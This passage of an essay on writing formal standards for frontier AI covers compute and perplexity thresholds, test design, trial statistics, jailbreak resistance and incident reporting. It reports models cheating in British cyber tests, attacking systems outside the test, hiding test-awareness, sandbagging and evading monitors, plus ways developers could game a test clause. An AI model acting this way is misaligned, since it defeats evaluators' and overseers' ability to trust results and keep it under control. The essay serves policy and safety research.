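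Supporters can reply that developers would otherwise write the rules alone. A committee in which civil society has a tenth of the seats still gives outsiders more influence than a company's own framework does. But people know that a framework is the company's own work. If the same company got a weak rule into a formal standard, the rule would look impartial and might gain legal force. Capture is therefore most dangerous where a standard brings legal benefits, and public funding for independent experts would be most useful there.

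Premature standards can also discourage experiments. O'Keefe and colleagues list a built-in preference for uniformity as a drawback of standardisation. If every developer had to use the same test for dangerous biology skills, fewer might look for a better one. Expiry dates and backups reduce this risk but don't remove it. Although NIST planned for the possibility that its algorithms would fail, US federal agencies have until 2035 to replace the older methods in all their systems, partly because so many applications and devices have encryption built in.

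An AI evaluation should be easier to replace than encryption, since a developer can run a new test without rebuilding its customers' devices. Legislators could still make replacement hard by writing a particular edition of a standard into law. They could avoid this by requiring the current edition, but they would then hand future decisions to the committee that writes the standard.

The most serious objection to formal standardisation is poor measurement, because a precise standard based on a bad test could give people false confidence. The best response is to standardise how developers describe their tests before setting a pass mark. If every developer reported which tools a model had, how testers tried to draw out its abilities and how often it succeeded, researchers could learn which tests predict real events. But a reporting standard wouldn't set a threshold for stopping a release, so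 in the meantime a company or government would have to make that decision on incomplete evidence.

### What a committee could standardise now

Terminology is the easiest thing to standardise first. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports that in 2024 NIST considered terminology, incident response plans and shared testing practices ready for standardisation. ISO and IEC are adding terms for advanced AI to their existing vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. A common definition of a doubled rate of AI research, for instance, would let readers compare Anthropic's threshold with OpenAI's without requiring either company to adopt the other's limit.

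Incident reporting also suits formal standardisation, because a report describes something that has already happened. A committee could decide what information to include and how to classify unauthorised access, while each government kept its own reporting deadline. A common format would let analysts count similar events at different companies, which would help with the shortage of known failures.

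Information security has the strongest existing base for formal standards. A model's weights are files, and security experts have long studied how people steal files. Developers can use established standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and encrypt the weights with validated products. They would also need protection against the model itself, because a capable model working inside the company's network may have access that an outside thief lacks.

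Auditors can use existing rules on sampling records, declaring conflicts of interest and reporting what a company refused to show them. These rules work in many industries and don't depend on what the auditor is examining. With frontier models, auditors would also need to state how much access they had, perhaps using the proposed AI Assurance Levels.

Standards committees can't yet set pass marks for dangerous capabilities or certify that a model is aligned with its developer's intentions. Interpretability methods are also too immature to prove that a model is safe. Shared capability tests could become formal standards sooner, but independent laboratories would first have to get similar results from the same model, and those results would have to predict what the model does outside the test.

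## What a formal standard for generative models would need to specify

A complete standard would need shared terms and a form for reporting incidents. It would also have to specify which models it applies to, which hazards it covers, how to test for them, how much risk is acceptable, what counts as evidence that safeguards work, which incidents companies must report, which changes require a new test, and how often to revise the text. No formal standard has settled all eight of these questions for frontier models.

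### What the standard applies to

A standard can apply to a model, to a product built on the model or to the developer. A dangerous skill such as finding software flaws belongs mostly to the model. A filter that blocks requests for malware belongs to the product, so a chatbot and a programming tool that share a model may need separate checks. Only the developer can protect the model's weights. A standard for frontier models would probably have to cover all three and specify which one each clause applies to.

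The standard should also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Product standards normally apply once something goes on sale, but OpenAI hadn't released the model that broke into Hugging Face.

A standard also needs a rule for deciding which models are powerful enough to fall under it. Laws mostly use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an auditor can compare the figure with hardware records.

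But compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would fall below California's threshold, although the law may still cover Anthropic because of a larger model.

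A capability index measures ability more directly. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, but that score has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so if a standard applied only to models scoring at least 155, it would be unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro was covered. Developers also get the score only after training, which is too late to apply rules about how the model is trained.

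A standard could use both and apply to any model that crosses either threshold. Developers of some large but weak models would then have to run tests they didn't need, but this seems a small burden compared with the benefit of covering an efficient model that a compute threshold alone would miss.

### The perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure. Developers first "pretrain" a model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *q*, its loss on that token is −ln *q*, and the average loss over many tokens is the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a log-perplexity of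 ln 2, or about 0.69.

OpenAI's figures cover a narrow range. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 40 percent for the correct token. At about 0.76, or 47 percent, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

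Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they gave no figure for it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they also didn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

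The most obvious difficulty is comparing scores between companies. Microsoft's AI chief objected that they aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason, thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that developers divide text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 800 on a page, but one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the first has a loss per token of 0.8 and the second 1.0. A committee could solve this by requiring every developer to use the same text and divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce its figures.

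On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer raised a more serious problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve. The figures below, from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, compare the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

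| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. It arises because step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity.

Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit in unhelpful ways. A developer close to the limit would want a worse score, and might get one by moving some training to a later stage that doesn't count. It might also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its reward instead of doing what its developer wants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), summarizing Anthropic's reply, notes that companies could use the wait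 to find better training methods, then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

Kaplan would combine a capability index with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is strong evidence that loss can't be the only limit. But a developer can track loss during pretraining, and Kaplan agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be afterwards. A standard could therefore use loss as an early warning to prepare tests, and base release decisions on the finished model.

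### Which hazards it covers

Companies' lists of dangers differ, so a committee would have to choose which ones the standard covers. It could start from the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI and Kaplan both want tests of whether people can still monitor a model. Evading monitoring may do no harm by itself, but it makes every other finding about the model less reliable.

A heading such as "cyberattacks" is too broad to test. Each hazard needs a scenario that specifies the attacker, the kind of help the model gives, the harm and a point of comparison. For example, a person with no security training uses the model to break into a medium-sized company's network, which they couldn't have done with a search engine. Testers can turn that scenario into an exercise, but they would need a different exercise for a skilled criminal group. The same model might be dangerous in the hands of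 the untrained person and add little to what the group can already do.

Any fixed list will also leave something out. Pachocki wrote that he didn't know which abilities would appear at the next level, and that OpenAI might not be testing for them. A committee writing in 2024 might not have thought to list weaknesses in new encryption schemes, which Claude helped to find two years later. The standard could require developers to look for unlisted dangers, perhaps by giving outside experts a set number of days with each model. An auditor could easily count the experts and the days, but judging how well the experts had searched would be much harder.

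### How to run the tests

The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* says a test score depends on the model, its settings, the software around it and the scoring. It argues that small changes to each could probably reorder the top five models completely on most benchmarks. Government testers haven't agreed on these choices. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) but objected that its methods differed from those of its US counterpart, CAISI.

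A standard would need to specify which tools a model can use during testing. AISI gave models internet access in a cyber test because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs, AI agents used that access to act against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. Banning internet access would be safer for bystanders, but the tests would then underestimate a model that looks up techniques as it works. As a compromise, testers could use an offline copy of useful websites.

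**Effort.** AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in one series of cyber tests so that it can compare their results. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without this cap the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. But capped results are a poor basis for safety decisions, because an attacker with money can buy more tokens. A standard could require one result at a fixed token budget and another at the largest budget a determined attacker could plausibly afford.

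Testers can count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, or only if it succeeds every time. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each of ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but only about a one in ten million chance of succeeding every time. The first measure is better for cyberattacks, because attackers can usually try again, and the second is better for medical advice, because a patient needs the answer to be right every time.

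**Grading.** In AISI's cyber tests, a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of text. All five models that AISI checked for cheating tried forbidden shortcuts, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked systems that weren't part of the test. When asked about their behaviour, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

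The standard should require testers to report separately any run in which a model copied the answer from a website or got it by attacking the computer running the test. Counting the first kind of run as a success would overstate the model's hacking ability, while scoring the second as zero would hide real skill. The reported figures could still be too low, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

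A model may have seen the test questions during training, a problem called contamination. Independent laboratories can keep their questions secret, but they normally have to send them to the developer's computers to get an answer, so the developer could record them. A standard would have to either prohibit recording and let auditors check for it, or require the developer to install a copy of the model at the laboratory. Installing a copy protects the questions better but puts the model's weights at greater risk.

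### How many trials are enough

If a model fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run can't prove that *p* is zero. It can only rule out failure rates that would have made such a run unlikely. For a 95 percent upper bound, set the chance of a clean run to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

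*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 percent, and 30,000 support one below 0.01 percent. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer with one failure would need about 475 trials to support a rate below 1 percent.

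Repeating the same few tasks adds little evidence about a model's failure rate. If testers run ten tasks 30 times each, they get 300 results, but a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the effective number of trials is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 19. Even if the model never failed, the results would support only a failure rate below roughly 15 percent. A standard should therefore set a minimum number of different tasks as well as a minimum number of runs.

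### Models that suspect a test

The arithmetic also holds only if a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes scenarios in which its models recognised a test and changed their behaviour, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, 30,000 clean trials are almost no evidence of how it will behave with customers.

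In its report, Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with capability tests. Models might "sandbag", or underperform on purpose, either because a person told them to or by their own choice. According to Kumari, Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. More realistic tests should help, but Anthropic concedes that its methods for measuring how often models recognise a test are imperfect.

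A standard could have testers run each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs that it is a test and one with subtle signs, and compare the results. If a model deletes a customer's files in 4 percent of runs of the subtle version and never in the obvious one, results from the obvious version are probably misleading. For capability tests, the developer could also train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to keep underperforming.

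The standard should not limit how often a model suspects it is being tested. Testers mostly detect this suspicion by reading the model's written reasoning, so a rule that allowed a model to mention a possible test in no more than 10 percent of cases would give developers a reason to train their models not to mention it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests, reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are already weakening. According to IT之家, Kaplan observed that Claude Mythos 5.1 was already better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked. The standard should require developers to publish how often their models mention a possible test, so that readers know how far to trust the other results, but it should not set a pass mark for that rate.

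### A sample clause for a cyber test

The following clause is hypothetical.

> Before anyone uses a new model outside its test environment, the developer shall test it on 100 cyberattack tasks that would each take a skilled professional 4 to 40 hours. The developer shall give the model ten attempts at each task, with standard security tools and up to 10 million tokens per attempt. The model solves a task if at least one attempt succeeds. If it solves 20 or more tasks, the developer shall not release it until an independent laboratory has confirmed that its safeguards meet this standard.

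The tasks go up to 40 hours because AISI's longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to show where the best models would begin to fail. The whole test could use 10 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. Preparing the tasks might cost more, because if they take 20 hours on average, timing one professional on all of them would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of work.

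The clause looks strict, but a developer could satisfy its letter in several ways without learning whether the model is dangerous:

- It could choose tasks that involve obscure old systems on which its model does badly.
- It could test the version that customers will get, which refuses most requests to hack. Each refusal would count as an unsolved task, even though someone might later get around the refusals.
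- It could allow 10 million tokens but give the model no way to keep notes, so that it loses track during long tasks.
- It could discard every run in which the model cheated, including those in which it broke out of the test.
- It could repeat the test with new tasks and report only the best result. A model that can solve 22 percent of such tasks has about a 28 percent chance of solving 19 or fewer out of 100. Over four tests, the chance of getting at least one such result is about 73 percent.

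Most of these gaps can be fixed. A laboratory could draw the tasks at random from a secret collection, test a version of the model without refusal training, and record each test before it starts so that none can go unreported. The gap involving notes is harder to close, because no list of tools will stay complete. The committee could add that the developer "shall make a reasonable effort to obtain the model's best performance". That would cover the missing notes, but an auditor would then have to judge what is reasonable, which is the kind of judgement a numerical clause was supposed to reduce.

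A better addition might require developers to disclose contrary evidence. If the developer's own security team had used the model to solve 40 similar tasks, the company would have to report this next to its official score of 19. If it did not, staff who knew of the higher result could show that the company had broken the rule.

### Thresholds and acceptable risk

The limit of 20 tasks describes an ability rather than a level of risk, so deciding whether 20 is too many requires connecting that ability with harm. In a simplified example, 100 people a year seriously try to shut down a hospital's computers, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. If a new model raised that chance to 1 percent, it would add 0.9 successful attacks a year. A government that would tolerate one extra attack per century would need safeguards that remove about 99 percent of the added risk.

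Nobody knows the inputs well enough to give exact probabilities, but a standard could still require developers to write down their assumptions and give a range for each. A regulator and a company might then agree that one attack per century is tolerable and differ only over how many people would attempt one. Research on past attackers could help estimate that number, but how many attacks to tolerate is for governments to decide.

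The standard also needs a rule for uncertain results. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had trouble finding an upper limit to its ability.

If the threshold were 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would be below it by the best estimate but far above it at the top of the interval. A standard that used the top of the interval would give developers a good reason to pay for better tests, because a narrower range might bring their models under the threshold. If the standard used the bottom, developers would benefit from imprecise tests, which would rarely put a model over the threshold. Using the top would sometimes delay a harmless model, but the burden of poor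 measurement would fall on the company best able to improve it.

### Evidence that safeguards work

If a filter catches all 30,000 dangerous requests in a test, its developer can conclude, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 requests like those in the test. Attackers, though, choose requests they think will get through. They learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt, so their attempts aren't independent. Once they find a method that works, they can repeat and share it, and the filter's failure rate for that method may jump from almost zero to nearly 100 percent.

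Adding a second filter may help less than expected if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two filters that each miss one request in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. But if the developer built both from the same model, a request that gets past one may well get past the other, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in 100. A standard should require developers to test their safeguards together, under attack, and not let them estimate the combined rate by multiplying separate results.

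Testers can also measure how much work an attack takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The experts still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

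A standard might require that a team of five specialists, with the same access as a customer, fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. This tests the safeguard against people who adapt, but the result depends heavily on who is in the team. A developer could hire a weak team, so the laboratory should choose the members, and the standard should state which AI tools they may use. The public also has far more than 200 hours to look for a jailbreak. Raconteur describes a much larger exercise in which 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful results, about one for every 29 attempts, and no model withstood them all.

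Since some attacks will succeed, the standard should also cover how developers detect and respond to them. It could set a maximum time for detecting a jailbreak in use, and another for blocking it or withdrawing the affected service. Testers could check the detection time by using a new jailbreak without warning the developer's monitoring staff.

### Which incidents to report, and when

Laws already set reporting deadlines, such as 72 hours in New York, but the definition of a reportable event matters at least as much. In one AISI test, staff had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model they were testing wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI says the attempt did no damage and leaked nothing. A definition that required actual harm would exclude this attempt, although other testers could learn a lot from it.

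If the definition of a reportable incident is too broad, serious cases could be lost among minor ones. If every broken rule counted and models cheated at the rates AISI found, a developer that ran 100,000 tests similar to AISI's would have to file between 7,800 and 14,100 reports. A workable standard might require individual reports when a model acts outside its permitted environment or someone suffers harm, and a quarterly total for lesser violations.

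The duty to report should cover whoever is running the model. AISI is a government tester, not a developer, so a rule that applied only to developers would miss both this case and the one involving real people.

The standard would also need to specify when the reporting deadline starts. If it starts when an event happens, a company may miss it before anyone notices the event. If it starts on discovery, a company that seldom checks its records will have little to report. Anthropic found one of its four incidents of unauthorised access only while preparing records for METR. The standard could count the deadline from discovery but also require companies to keep complete records and search them at fixed intervals. Companies could report the basic facts within, say, three days and give a full explanation a month later.

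### Changes that require a new test

Developers often improve a model without pretraining a new one. Faisal cites Anthropic's figures showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its capability index. A rule that required new tests only after new pretraining would not have required any for this increase.

The standard could instead require a full test when an index that takes fewer resources to run rises by a set amount. It would then need to specify which earlier version to compare against. With a trigger of 8 points, comparing each Sonnet version with the one before would not have required a test, because the increases were 3 and 7 points. Comparing with the last version to go through the full test would have required one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 10 points higher.

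A developer could make a product more dangerous without changing the model, for example by giving it internet access, raising the number of tokens it can use or removing a filter that annoyed customers. After any such change, the developer should rerun at least the tests whose results it might affect. Customers could also make the product more dangerous by retraining the model or connecting it to new tools. The developer can't test every combination, but it could publish the conditions it tested and require business customers who go beyond those conditions to run their own tests.

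Outsiders can also find better ways to use an old model. A standard could therefore require a new test after a fixed time, perhaps six months, even if the developer has changed nothing. Retesting would cost more for a company with many models on sale, which would give it a reason to retire old ones.

### When to revise the standard

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. At the February pace, task length would grow about 34-fold in two years, which is how long it can easily take to write a standard. It would grow nearly 7,000-fold in the five years between ISO's regular reviews. The pace may not last that long, but two later models exceeded it.

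A committee could put the parts that change slowly, such as the definitions and the duty to report, in the main text and review them every few years. The tasks, token budgets and numerical limits could go in a separate document that a smaller group updates several times a year. That group could make the standard much stricter or looser by choosing different tasks, so its members should have to publish their reasons and consult outsiders before changing a limit, even if they keep the tasks secret.

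Fixed dates for updating the test may not be enough on their own. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up in April 2024. A schedule based on the earlier pace would soon have been too slow. The standard could also require new tasks whenever the best model solves more than half of the current ones, because a test loses its value once the strongest models pass nearly all of it.

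The standard should also specify what happens if the new tasks are late. If the old test expired, a delay by the group would remove the requirement, and companies with members in the group might be in no hurry. The committee could instead treat every new model as having crossed the threshold, and require the stronger safeguards, until the new tasks are ready. Developers would then have a reason to help finish the work on time, though a small company might have to apply those safeguards because of a delay it had no power to prevent.
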